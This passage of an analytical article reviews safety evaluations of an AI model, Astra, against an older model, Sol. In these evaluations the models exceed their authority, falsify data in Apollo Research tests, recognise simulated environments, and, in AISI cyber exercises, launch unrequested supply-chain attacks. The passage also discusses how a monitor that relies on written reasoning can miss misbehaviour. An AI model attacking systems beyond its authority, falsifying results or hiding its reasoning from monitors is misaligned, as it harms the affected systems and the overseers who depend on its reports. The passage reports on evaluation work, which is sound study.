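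The two zeros show that Astra behaved better than Sol on those tests. Sol is a rough positive control for the planted shortcut, because the test can expose a model that behaves as Sol does. If Astra had Sol's 55.4% rate, ten independent runs would all be clean about three times in 10,000. Astra could still exceed its authority in a situation the test doesn't cover. OpenAI makes the same point, noting that the test contains only two planted services in unusually difficult tasks.

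(On OpenAI's launch page, Sol's rate is 48% on what appears to be the same test. The two figures may come from different settings.)

The fourth row comes closest to operational testing. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had each model produce a new final turn. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the tasks are independent, the 95% intervals for the rate of flagged cases are roughly 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

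The monitor is a more serious concern because it relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor caught all of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only half of Astra's, Astra's true total would be 68 cases, almost as many as Sol's 73. OpenAI's tests suggest that the monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without the reasoning, so the gap in detection may be smaller for those. Checking a random sample of unflagged tasks from both models by hand would help settle the question, but serious cases are so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

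Astra also showed signs of recognising the simulation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model's output mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes the improvement more credible, but a model may recognise a test without its output showing it. OpenAI describes the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers set different tasks.

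Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, was more cautious about its own results. In one of its simulated tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at high reasoning effort, Astra mentioned in 41% of Apollo's samples that it was being tested. Because Astra was so often aware of the testing and there was so little time for it, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about alignment (whether the model pursues what its developers and users intend).

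### Reading AISI's figure of 29.2%

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra on difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises. In some runs, the model attacked software outside the exercise without being asked to. AISI published the finding on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never completed one.

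The result shows that Astra can take this kind of action without being asked to, at least in a simulation. OpenAI's planted-shortcut test also gave the model a very hard cyber task and an opportunity to exceed its authority, but it produced a rate of zero. One clean test can therefore establish little about similar situations.

The 29.2% is not a forecast for ordinary users, because AISI designed the scenarios around real incidents in which models had behaved this way and switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such activity. The rate also depends heavily on details of the test. OpenAI's system card gives an earlier AISI result of 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. The 95% interval for that result is about 9% to 15%, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference from 29.2%. The scenarios, the version of the model or the definition of an attack may have changed.

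In that earlier test, the attacks fell by a factor of 30, to 2 in 500 runs, when AISI made the instructions rule out internet access more explicitly. If 90% of real tasks of this kind carried the explicit instruction, the overall rate would be about 1.6%. Nobody knows the real proportion, or how often customers set such tasks at all. But the two remaining attacks disprove the claim that a clear instruction always prevents the behaviour.

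Astra did worse than both older models on AISI's test, whereas most of OpenAI's results showed improvement. The training that made Astra more careful on OpenAI's tests may not have covered the behaviour AISI tested. Greater skill could also have helped Astra complete attacks that Sol would have abandoned, though AISI found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often in general. Both sets of results could be right if Astra is safer on everyday work but more dangerous on hard, unsupervised cyber tasks. A customer planning such tasks should give AISI's result more weight than the average across ordinary coding.

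AISI considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, its attack rate in real environments would be much lower. However, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their authority, so a model's belief that its targets are fake is not a dependable safeguard.

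AISI built this test from known failures. It found them valuable for designing tests, but regards discovering failures that no earlier model has shown as an urgent, unsolved problem.
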